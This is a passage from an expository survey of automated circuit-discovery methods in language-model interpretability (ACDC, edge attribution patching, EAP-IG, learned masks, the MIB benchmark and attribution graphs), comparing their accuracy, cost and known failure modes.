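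No ablation method was best on every task either. Zero ablation made the toy models trivial but reduced the IOI score from 0.869 to 0.539. On induction, it gave circuits with lower loss, although it should be the more destructive of the two methods. Conmy and colleagues suspected that zeroing does more harm to components that work against the right answer.

The thresholds in the runs described here range from about 0.004 to 0.56, and the method does not determine which value is correct. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) chose a threshold for each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, by trying 11 values per model and looking for a good compromise between circuit size and KL divergence. The models had to copy a word from an earlier sequence of random words. Moving one step from the chosen threshold, a factor of about 2.5,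 made the circuit two to three times larger or smaller.

The circuit ACDC finds also depends on the order in which it tests the edges. In the induction experiments, ACDC did better when it went through the heads in each layer from the lowest number to the highest, although the numbering is arbitrary. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this on IOI in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They reordered the heads within each layer and kept everything else the same, including the threshold of 0.00398. The circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in every run, while 608 appeared in at least one. The circuits' average accuracy was about 91%, so the differences didn't come from a few failed searches.

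Bayat Makou and colleagues found similar variation when they repeated a search with newly drawn words of the same frequency. Two circuits from the 70-million-parameter model shared about 79% of their combined edges, but two from the largest model shared only 38%. Yet in all but the smallest model, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy, and circuits found with rare words mostly worked on common ones and vice versa. In those models, a core of edges shared by most conditions was enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

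This is good evidence that ACDC finds something real in models larger than GPT-2 small, but weak grounds for interpreting any single edge. If ACDC finds different circuits for two tasks, the difference may come from the search. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running ACDC several times and keeping the edges found in most runs, which raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points in their experiments.

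### Heads that work against the answer

ACDC also tends to miss IOI's negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, because they make the right answer less likely. When ACDC was set to maximise logit difference, it didn't keep them at any threshold. Even with KL divergence, which penalises removing them, it kept their edges only at very low thresholds. At a threshold of 0.00398, it kept 443 edges, including some from both negative heads, but it also included heads such as 9.2 and 11.11 that the IOI study never mentioned. These may be mistakes, or real parts of the circuit that the study missed.

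*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) showed that head 10.7, one of the negative heads, is useful on ordinary text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again because it has just appeared. When the model is about to repeat a word like this, head 10.7 attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely. In IOI, the name movers predict "Mary", which also appears earlier in the sentence, so the head lowers its logit too, even though "Mary" is the correct answer.

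To measure how much of the head's behavior this mechanism explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does. The mechanism alone accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions across ordinary web text. It also helps explain why knocking out all three name movers in the IOI study hardly hurt performance. With no name movers predicting "Mary", the negative heads have much less to suppress, and McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the model's recovery to this.

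A search only for parts that help with the task will therefore leave out parts that shape the model's actual output. McDougall and colleagues warned that such methods can't explain the behaviour faithfully.

### The OR gate

ACDC's clearest failure needs only two inputs. Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer in which two attention heads, x and y, each output 1, and an MLP combines them:

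output = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The output is therefore 1 if either head is on and 0 if both are off, which makes this an OR gate. With zero ablation, cutting an edge sets that input to 0. Suppose ACDC tests x first:

| Step | x | y | Output | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1 | – |
| Cut x | 0 | 1 | 1 − ReLU(0) = 1 | Nothing changes, so x goes for good |
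| Cut y | 0 | 0 | 1 − ReLU(1) = 0 | The output changes, so y stays |

ACDC returns a circuit that contains only y, although the model uses both heads in the same way. If ACDC had tested y first, it would have returned only x. This is one way the order of the edges can change the result.

The one-input circuit is perfectly faithful, since its output is identical to the model's. It is also the smallest such circuit, so ACDC succeeds by the usual definition of a circuit as a minimal subgraph. But the circuit fails the IOI team's second criterion, completeness, because knocking out y destroys the circuit but has no effect on the model. The other methods did no better on this gate. Head importance scores found neither input, because at x = y = 1 a slight change in either head has no effect on the output. Subnetwork probing found one input along with several parts that don't belong.

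Denoising finds both inputs to an OR gate, since restoring either one is enough to switch the output back on. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, added denoising to ACDC. Their version tests each edge by both noising and denoising, adds the two changes in KL divergence and compares the sum with the threshold. It uses both tests because denoising alone can miss an AND gate, which needs all its inputs at once.

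They ran the two kinds of search on GPT-2 small with 30 random seeds each. For circuits of the same size, the combined version varied less from run to run, and removing its circuits damaged the model more, so it had missed less of the mechanism. The combined version also let them sort the edges. Those that appear only when breaking the behaviour should belong to AND gates, those that appear only when restoring it to OR gates, and those that appear both ways to parts whose effects add up. The sorting works only if the two searches return about the same number of edges, since otherwise additive edges end up in the wrong group.

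In the IOI circuit, the inputs to an OR gate nearly always came from heads of the same class, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. AND gates usually joined heads with different roles. So when ACDC drops half of an OR gate, it probably loses a spare copy more often than a whole step of the algorithm. That matters less for understanding how the model solves the task than for switching the behaviour off, because the spare copy will keep the behaviour going. The combined search didn't make the circuits noticeably more faithful, and the paper that introduced it concedes that this makes the search's advantage hard to demonstrate.

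Conmy and colleagues thought the OR gate problem had many easy fixes, but that nobody yet knew which improvements would help most on real language models.

### The cost of testing every edge

ACDC took 8 minutes to find the nine-head IOI circuit on one NVIDIA A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). That run gave each head a single input. Searches that gave each head separate query, key and value inputs and kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

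The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model has 2.7 times as many heads as the 160-million-parameter one, but its graph has about 81,000 edges, 7 times as many. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU-hours for all their searches, which limited how many repeats and thresholds they could try. The original ACDC code failed on Pythia models, so they used a library called AutoCircuit instead. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), which introduced AutoCircuit, reports that the library ran ACDC much faster than the official code on a two-layer model.

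Lower numerical precision speeds up each test, but it can round small differences to zero. The 8-bit format used in *PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has a smallest step of about 0.016, so it loses a difference of 0.004, which would decide whether ACDC keeps an edge at the lower IOI threshold. *PAHQ* therefore runs the head under test at full precision and the other heads in 8 bits. On GPT-2, this cut ACDC's running time by about 80% and its memory use by about 30%, but the search still tests the edges one by one.

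## Faster searches with gradients and learned masks

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests. This is slow but manageable in GPT-2 small, where Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, counted between about 3,400 and 20,000 forward passes per search across ten behaviours. Larger models have far more edges. The counting method that gives 32,491 edges for GPT-2 small gives about 1.6 million for Llama-3.1 8B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) needed 97 minutes on their slowest task to patch all 1,024 of that model's heads, one at a time. At the same rate, patching every edge once would take more than three months.

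Some methods estimate the effect of every edge from gradients, and others train a mask that covers all the edges together. Both are faster than testing edges one by one.

### Estimating every edge at once

Developers train neural networks with backpropagation, which works backwards from the output and computes the gradient for every internal value in a single pass. The gradient measures how fast the output changes as that value changes. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, uses these gradients to predict what patching would do:

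estimated effect of patching node u = (corrupted output of u − clean output of u) × gradient of the measure with respect to u's output

The outputs are vectors, so the multiplication is a dot product. The formula assumes that the gradient is constant between the clean and corrupted values. If a node's one-dimensional output falls from 2 to 0.5 and the gradient is 0.4, the estimated effect is −1.5 × 0.4 = −0.6.

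Aaquib Syed, Can Rager and Arthur Conmy applied the idea to edges later that year, and called the result edge attribution patching (EAP). It has three steps:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store what every node puts out.
2. Do the same on the clean prompt.
3. Run backpropagation from the measure, usually the logit difference, and store the gradient at the input of every node.

The score of the edge from u to v is the change in u's output multiplied by the gradient at v's input. All the edges that leave u share the same change, and all the edges that enter v at the same input share the same gradient. Two forward passes and one backward pass are therefore enough to score every edge, whether there are 32,491 edges or 1.6 million. The researcher then ranks the edges and keeps as many as the circuit should have. One run gives circuits of every size, whereas ACDC needs a new search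 for each threshold.

Attribution patching's estimates can be badly wrong. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared them with exact patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006, so attribution patching gave almost no information about which MLP outputs mattered.

### Saturation

The gradient estimate can be wrong when part of the model has stopped responding to increases in its input. Suppose a part computes min(a, 1), which rises with a until a reaches 1 and then stays flat. If a is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching changes the output from 1 to 0, an effect of −1. But the gradient at a = 3 is 0, so the estimate is (0 − 3) × 0 = 0. The input a would rank at the bottom even though patching it removes the whole output.

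Hanna and colleagues' 2024 method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over points between the corrupted and clean values. IG stands for integrated gradients, an earlier method for explaining a network's output. The gradient is 1 from 0 to 1 and 0 from 1 to 3, so its average between 0 and 3 is 1/3. The estimate becomes −3 × 1/3 = −1, which is exact.

A program can only average over a limited number of points. Hanna and colleagues used five, and Mueller and colleagues followed them in MIB. With points at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, only the first has a gradient of 1, so the estimate is −0.6. Its magnitude is 40% too small, but the input no longer looks irrelevant.

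EAP-IG has two versions. One blends the clean and corrupted prompts at the model's input and runs the mixture through the network, which takes about five passes for five interpolation points. The other blends the activations at each layer in turn, so the number of passes also grows with the number of layers. In GPT-2 small, it needs about 60.

Most of a straight line between the two values can still lie where the gradient is flat. A later method, EAP-GP, uses a curved path that follows the model's gradients. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) say in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that it takes about twice as much computation as EAP-IG for the same number of steps. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) cite a figure of about five times in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, and used EAP-IG for that reason.

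Punzo and colleagues used EAP-IG on models that people might use, to find the circuit that makes a model predict an animate noun after "The victim was examined by the" and an inanimate one after "The victim was blinded by the". In Qwen 3 4B, 1.74% of the edges were enough for 85% faithfulness, while Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and GPT-2 small needed between 7% and 13%. When they repeated the search with different prompts, the circuits shared 80–100% of their combined edges. The circuits that ACDC found in the largest Pythia model shared only 38%, though the tasks were different and ACDC's circuits were much smaller.

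On the same task, small circuits found with gradient estimates were much less accurate. Bayat Makou and colleagues cut EAP-IG's circuits to the size of ACDC's in their word-copying experiment. In the four larger Pythia models, EAP-IG's circuits kept 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 79–99% for ACDC's. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as ACDC to do about as well.

### Changing the backward pass

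RelP (relevance patching) corrects the gradients without averaging over extra points, so it still takes two forward passes and one backward pass. It replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that passes credit for an output back through the network layer by layer. For many operations, this means treating part of the calculation as a constant during the backward pass.

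The min(a, 1) example shows why this can help. At a = 3, the output of 1 equals 3 × 1/3. If the backward pass holds the factor 1/3 fixed, the coefficient is 1/3 and the estimate is again −1, which is exact here because the corrupted value is 0. With a corrupted value of 2, the true effect would be 0, but the estimate would be (2 − 3) × 1/3 ≈ −0.33, while the ordinary gradient would correctly give 0. The method therefore introduces errors of its own, and experiments are needed to determine whether it helps overall.

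In Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' tests, it raised the correlation with exact patching for GPT-2 Large's MLP outputs from 0.006 to 0.956. The improvement was largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

RelP also holds attention weights constant. This keeps the calculation stable, but it leaves out any effect a component has by changing where a head attends. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads act mostly in this way, by shifting the name movers' attention away from "John".

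In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) tried to make this approach work. They found that ordinary gradients fail because a head's attention weights always add up to 1, so when one weight falls, the others rise. Suppose a head gives half its attention to each of two tokens, and both supply the value 1. Removing either token's attention score changes nothing, because all the attention moves to the other token, and the gradient for each score is close to zero. Removing both scores moves the attention to a third token with the value 0, and the output falls to 0. This is the same OR gate that ACDC failed to handle, but inside a single attention head.

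Their method, gradient interaction modifications (GIM), makes three changes to the backward pass:

- It recalculates the attention weights as if the head spread its attention more evenly. Tokens with different values then affect the gradient, so the gains and losses no longer cancel.
- It holds the scale of the normalisation step constant. Otherwise, the step partly hides the removal of one component by amplifying the rest.
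- It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input.

The last change corrects double counting. For example, if an input of 3 gives a query of 3 × 4 = 12 and a key of 3 × 5 = 15, their product is 180. Setting the input to 0 lowers the product by 180. But the gradient adds the effect through the query to the effect through the key, which gives an estimated drop of 3 × (4 × 15 + 12 × 5) = 360, twice the true figure.

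Edin and colleagues acknowledge that these corrections are crude. Halving is right only if the component affects both factors equally, and a component that feeds only the query shouldn't lose half its credit. The attention correction assumes that a patch always disturbs all the competing scores together. But ignoring the problem is also risky, because they found attention scores that compensate for one another in every input they examined, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input.

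### Scores for each token position

EAP normally adds up an edge's effects over all the tokens in a prompt. If an edge raises the right answer's score by 0.5 at one token and lowers it by 0.5 at another, its total is 0 and EAP leaves it out of the circuit. Even when the effects don't cancel, the total doesn't show that a head does different jobs at different tokens, as head 1.4 does in the Docstring circuit.

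Tal Haklay and colleagues, in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025), extended EAP to score edges separately by position. The seventh token may be a name in one prompt and a verb in the next, so they divide each prompt into spans labelled by role, such as the first name or the final verb, and line up the spans instead of the token numbers. A language model can define the spans and label the prompts, so a person doesn't have to. The resulting circuits had a better trade-off between size and faithfulness than circuits that ignored position.

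### Learned masks

Gradient methods still estimate the effect of changing one edge while everything else stays as it is. A learned mask changes many edges together. Each edge gets a number between 0 and 1, which sets how much of its clean value it carries, with the corrupted value making up the rest. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers but leaves the model's weights alone. The training objective has two parts:

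loss = difference from the full model's behaviour + penalty × amount of the graph kept

A larger penalty gives a smaller but less faithful circuit. After training, the researcher keeps the edges with high numbers and cuts the rest.

Subnetwork probing, which Steven Cao, Victor Sanh and Alexander Rush introduced in 2021, originally learned a mask over a model's weights. Conmy and colleagues adapted it to mask whole components when they compared it with ACDC. Edge Pruning, by Adithya Bhaskar and colleagues (2024), learns a separate mask value for each edge. This takes more memory because the model has to store every component's output, instead of just a running sum in the residual stream, so that each later component can receive its own mixture of those outputs.

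The largest model Bhaskar and colleagues searched was CodeLlama 13B, a programming model with about 3.9 million edges by the same count. They compared the circuits found when the model was prompted to do a task with an instruction and with examples. Each circuit used less than 0.04% of the edges and matched the full model's performance, and the two overlapped substantially.

Another mask-learning method, *IBCircuit* (2026), replaces the size penalty with an information bottleneck, which limits how much information can pass through the mask. According to Seth and colleagues, it needs only clean prompts, so it can be used where nobody knows how to write good corrupted ones. In GPT-2 small, it recovered the hand-made IOI circuit better than the other methods tested, including ACDC, but ACDC recovered the Greater-Than circuit better.

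An ordinary mask gives a circuit of only one size, and researchers who want several sizes must train several masks. Training can also be unstable, and the result depends on the chosen penalty. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, removed the penalty and trained one set of scores for all sizes. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a random budget k, the number of parts the circuit may keep.
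2. Convert the scores into mask values between 0 and 1 that add up to k.
3. Run the model with each part blended between its clean and corrupted values accordingly.
4. Adjust the scores to make the clean prompt's answer more likely.

Parts that help even when the budget is tiny rank highest, and each circuit contains all the smaller ones. Arora and colleagues estimate that training separate masks for each size takes about 50 times as much compute. They also proved that after one step of plain gradient descent, their scores are on average a form of integrated gradients. Further training can therefore be seen as correcting the kind of estimate that EAP-IG makes.

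Their method patches everything outside the circuit and rewards parts that preserve the behaviour. JuntaLearner, from Vaidyanathan and colleagues, instead patches a set of heads at the same time and rewards sets whose removal damages the behaviour most. The sets start large and shrink during training, going from 142 heads to 7 in five stages on Llama-3.1 8B. Large sets can include a head along with its backups, so the backups can't compensate for the head and make it look unimportant.

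One-at-a-time patching badly misranks such heads in the IOI circuit, giving the backup name movers an effect of 0.74 and the main name movers only 0.14. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues held varying sets of later heads at their clean values, so that they couldn't compensate, the main name movers had the larger effect, 1.16 against 0.60. But holding all the later heads fixed during JuntaLearner's training made its circuits worse in GPT-2 small and Llama, and had mixed effects in Qwen3 1.7B. Starting with large sets helped in all three models.

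### One policy for many behaviours

All these methods start from scratch for each behaviour. In MechRL, Khadka trained a single neural network, called a policy, to do the pruning. Given the remaining edges of GPT-2 small, the policy cuts up to 30 of them, cuts every edge that leaves one component, or stops. It receives a reward for making the circuit smaller and a heavy penalty if faithfulness falls below a target. Faithfulness here is 1 minus the ratio of the circuit's KL divergence from the full model to the divergence when every edge is cut.

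The policy learned from twelve behaviours, though these were four versions each of IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring. Khadka then tried it on seven new behaviours without further training. Its circuits had a faithfulness of 0.997 for choosing a pronoun and 0.826 for a simple syllogism. Brief extra training on each behaviour raised the syllogism's score to 0.92 and cut its circuit from 1,175 edges to 290. Policies trained from scratch on the new behaviours for more than twice as long still returned larger circuits, so the original policy had learned something general about pruning.

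The comparison with older methods is less flattering. In the table, each cell gives the number of edges, with faithfulness in brackets. The target was 0.9, and the last three rows are behaviours the policy hadn't seen in its main training:

| Behaviour | ACDC | Forward passes for ACDC | EAP-IG | MechRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 (0.90) | 11,918 | 1,000 (0.91) | 1,123 (0.96) |
| Greater-Than | 84 (0.94) | 4,383 | 100 (0.93) | 464 (0.98) |
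| Docstring | 502 (0.94) | 19,940 | 2,000 (0.90) | 725 (0.89) |
| Gendered pronoun | 67 (0.94) | 4,155 | 100 (0.98) | 390 (0.99) |
| Subject–verb agreement | 163 (0.91) | 6,590 | 700 (0.92) | 440 (0.94) |
| Capital of a country | 113 (0.72) | 5,171 | 3,000 (0.89) | 650 (0.89) |

ACDC found the smallest circuit that met the target for nine of the ten behaviours. On the tenth, capitals, it did not meet the target. EAP-IG did well when a behaviour depended on a few edges, but needed thousands of edges when the behaviour was more spread out.

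Running the policy takes about 2,500 forward passes, fewer than ACDC, but the extra training behind the last three rows takes roughly 40,000 more per behaviour, twice as many as ACDC's longest search. Training the original policy took about 600,000. Khadka doesn't claim any saving in total compute.

The policy can't handle 32,000 edges, so it also depends on EAP-IG to select 3,000 candidates first. It can never recover an edge outside that list. Khadka excluded induction because a faithful circuit in GPT-2 small needed a list of about 16,000 candidates.

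Within the list, the policy improved on EAP-IG's ranking. Between 30% and 50% of the edges it kept would have been left out of a circuit of the same size built from the top-scoring edges. Deleting these edges reduced faithfulness for nine of the ten behaviours. This is good evidence that the gradient scores misrank edges that matter, whether or not reinforcement learning is a good way to correct the ranking.

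### Results on MIB

MIB's circuit track lets researchers compare many of these methods on the same prompts. It covers GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are IOI, two-digit addition and subtraction, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions at two levels of difficulty. Not every model can do every task, which leaves twelve combinations.

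For each combination, MIB builds circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the graph to all of it, and plots faithfulness against size. It then calculates two scores:

- **CPR** (circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- **CMD** (circuit–model distance) is the area between the curve and 1, the full model's level. Lower is better.

A curve that stayed at 1 would have a CPR of about 1 and a CMD of about 0. Random rankings get a CPR of about 0.25, because the curve rises from 0 to 1 only as the circuit grows from half the graph to the whole. Like faithfulness, CPR can exceed 1 when the circuits leave out edges that work against the right answer.

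A method's two scores can also come from different circuits. For CPR, MIB's baselines keep the edges that help most, while for CMD they keep the edges with the largest effects in either direction, including harmful ones.

In Mueller and colleagues' original comparison, the version of EAP-IG that blends inputs did best overall. Exact edge patching had the highest CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small, at 2.30, but scored only 1.21 in Qwen, where EAP-IG scored 1.63. Exact patching was so slow that the team used fewer prompts for it, which may explain part of the gap. It also measures each edge alone, so even exact scores may not identify the best set of edges.

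Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition that used the benchmark's private test set. Three teams entered the circuit track with eight methods between them. The table shows CPR first and CMD second, with dashes where a team submitted no result:

| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI | Llama-3.1 8B, IOI | Llama-3.1 8B, multiple choice |
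|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.20 / 0.03 | 0.26 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.01 | 1.00 / 0.09 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 1.85 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.02 | 2.08 / 0.01 | 1.05 / 0.14 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 1.82 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.01 | 1.60 / 0.01 | 0.79 / 0.13 |
| Combined methods | 2.43 / 0.03 | 1.88 / 0.02 | – | – |
| Better edge selection | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.71 / 0.01 | 2.39 / 0.01 | 1.22 / 0.45 |
| Scoring whole paths | 2.24 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.57 | – | – |

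The combined method averages the scores of EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and an Edge Pruning mask that starts from EAP-IG's scores. The edge-selection team kept EAP-IG but rescored the edges on resampled sets of prompts. They dropped edges that seemed to help in some samples and hurt in others, then used an optimiser to assemble the circuit. This worked well on most tasks but gave a poor CMD of 0.45 on Llama's multiple-choice questions.

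Arad and colleagues named no overall winner, because the best method depended on the score. With so many results missing, the competition mostly shows that additions that take little compute can improve EAP-IG. GIM, which also builds on EAP, later had a reported mean CPR of 2.13 on the public test set, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for plain EAP. Its CMD was about the same as EAP-IG's.

Arora and colleagues' mask then took first place on the official leaderboard. In September 2026, its mean CPR was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. A score of 5.6 can only come from enormous overshoot, which probably results from training the mask to make the logit difference as large as possible.

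A month later, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the mask's published circuits with JuntaLearner's on CMD, which penalises overshoot and on which lower is better. Averaging their figures over the twelve combinations gives about 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for the mask. Random edge circuits score about 0.7 in MIB. The leaderboard's winner, the mask, is therefore a poor choice for reproducing what the model does. But its circuits did recover the behaviour at smaller sizes than JuntaLearner's, so the way it ranks parts of the model is useful for finding those that promote an answer.

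### How far the searches reach

Of these searches, the one using Edge Pruning covered the largest model, CodeLlama 13B. The largest model in MIB has 8 billion parameters. Lieberum and colleagues studied the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, but they mapped only the last stage of its circuit.

The size of the graph also depends on how finely researchers divide the model. Arora and colleagues scored every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1 8B separately at every token. With 14,336 neurons in each of 32 layers, a ten-token prompt requires about 4.6 million scores, which is more than the number of edges in CodeLlama's graph. They trained each method for 5,000 steps.

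With the gradient methods, the number of passes through the model no longer grows with the number of edges, but memory can still be a limit. Mueller and colleagues could run uniform gradient sampling, an edge-mask method, only on the two smallest models because it needed too much memory on the others. Limited memory or access to GPUs may also explain the competition's missing results.

JuntaLearner trained in 14–16 minutes on the Llama task that took 97 minutes with exact patching. It was 2 to 8 times slower than exact patching on GPT-2 small and Qwen3 1.7B, which have few enough heads to test one by one. It searched only attention heads in these experiments, so the Llama times are for a graph of 1,024 nodes that excludes the MLP layers and the 1.6 million edges.

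Seth and colleagues' toolkit puts thirteen search methods in one library. The developers have tested six of the implementations, including EAP-IG, ACDC and *IBCircuit*, across several model families. They have checked the other seven, including their version of RelP, only on IOI in GPT-2. They recommend EAP-IG as the default.

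## Searching over features and sparse weights

A search like ACDC can automatically return a circuit of heads and MLP layers, but a person still has to work out what each part does, which is hard partly because each part does several things, as head 1.4 does in the Docstring circuit. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small contains 3,072 neurons, and an edge between two MLP layers covers all of them. Single neurons are not much easier to interpret, because most respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts.

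One response is to keep the model and redraw its graph with features as the nodes. Another is to train a different model whose parts are simple enough to understand.

### Circuits of features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, redrew the graph of Pythia-70M, a small language model. They trained sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of each layer. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild an activation vector from a few directions in a large dictionary:

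activation = f₁ × v₁ + f₂ × v₂ + … + constant + error

Each v is a feature's direction, and each f is how active that feature is, which is zero for most features on a given token. In this model, each dictionary has 32,768 features, 64 times as many as the vector has numbers. The error is the part of the vector that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, between 1% and 15% of the variance. Marks and colleagues include the error in the graph as a separate node, so the graph still accounts for the whole model, although nobody can interpret the error nodes.

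They then scored nodes and edges with averaged gradients, much as EAP-IG does, and kept those above a threshold. On subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. This comparison overstates the features' advantage, because each error node counts as one node but holds an entire vector. Removing the residual stream's error nodes badly damaged the circuits. The circuit the team explained in most detail, for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21.

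Their practical test is more convincing. They trained a classifier on Pythia's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman. On balanced data, the classifier got the profession right 61.9% of the time, and its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. The team read through the 67 features in its circuit, judged 55 irrelevant to the profession and switched those off. Accuracy rose to 88.5%, and the match with gender fell to 54%, close to chance. After some retraining on the original biased data, accuracy reached 93.1%, about the same as for a classifier trained on balanced data. The team gave up on doing the same with neurons because they could interpret almost none.

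Shlegeris wanted to judge explanations by this kind of result, but it depended on a person reading 67 features. In another experiment, Marks and colleagues automated the choice of behaviours. A program grouped passages of text by the model's activations or gradients, treated each group as a behaviour and searched for its circuit. These groups had no corrupted prompts, so the program estimated the effect of setting each feature to zero.

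It produced thousands of circuits. One group contained text like "A3 … A", which the model continues with "4". Its circuit combines features that copy the 3 with a feature that advances to the next item in a sequence. In another group, the next word was always "to", and the circuit revealed two mechanisms that the grouping had merged. However, the features came without labels, and Marks and colleagues described evaluating the groups and circuits as an open problem. The pipeline therefore chooses behaviours and localises them automatically, but does not explain them.

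### Building an attribution graph

A sparse autoencoder describes the model's state between computations, so the search still has to estimate what happens inside each MLP layer. A transcoder instead describes the computation, using a few active features to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic extended this idea in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained dictionaries of up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model from 2024.

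Substituting these features for the MLP layers gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's on only half of the test prompts, all of which the original got right without being very confident. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local version for each prompt they study, which adds back whatever the features missed as error terms and freezes the attention patterns and normalisation at their values on that prompt. The local version gives exactly the same output as the original, but this isn't evidence that the features are right, because the error terms would make any dictionary match.

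With so much frozen, features affect one another linearly, and each edge has an exact value in the local version:

edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The edges into a feature add up to its input. A program computes the graph as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt, and record the attention patterns, active features and errors.
2. Start from the predicted token and run a backward pass through the frozen model. This gives the weight from every earlier feature, input token and error term.
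3. Multiply each weight by the source's activation to get the edges.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with each active feature as the target.

Since roughly a hundred features are active at each token, a ten-token prompt needs about 1,000 backward passes. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the program prunes the graph. It takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node to add up to 1. If A is the resulting table of edges, the influence of each node on every other, along paths of any length, is

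influence = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

For example, suppose feature F supplies 0.75 of the output's input, and the token "Digital" supplies 0.5 of F's input. The token's influence through F is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. By default, the program keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the total influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

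The threshold is arbitrary, and Ameisen and colleagues chose it by hand to make the graphs readable. The table shows its effect on one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features that are still in the graph:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
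| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

### Reading the graph

The steps so far are automatic, but a pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. A person labels the features by looking at the texts that activate them and the tokens they promote, then merges features with the same role into "supernodes". For example, in the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts, but they can be merged because only the word's first letter, D, matters here.

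Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping with clustering methods, but none could produce all the groups they needed. They also found human labels more reliable than automatic ones, though people make mistakes too. Even in two-digit addition, where they could check a feature against every possible problem, they first thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

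Anthropic estimated that each circuit takes a few hours of work, even for prompts of only tens of words. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The case studies they published are successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Language models have since taken over some of the grouping (*LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*) and some of the analysis (*Circuit Oracle*).

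Some of the failures have known causes. Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph can't show why a head attends where it does, a limitation it shares with RelP. If "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later, the graph shows only that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It leaves out the induction head's match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which researchers had already understood by other methods. A graph can also contain too many error nodes to interpret. When a user disguised a request for malware with odd capitals and misspellings, almost every node on the disguised words was an error node, and nobody could trace why the model refused. The graphs also omit inactive features, even when the model's answer depends on something having switched them off.

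### Testing the graph on the original model

A graph describes the replacement model, so each mechanism in it is a hypothesis about the original model. Lindsey and colleagues tested one hypothesis on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The hypothesis, based on the graph, was that "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut alongside this two-step route.

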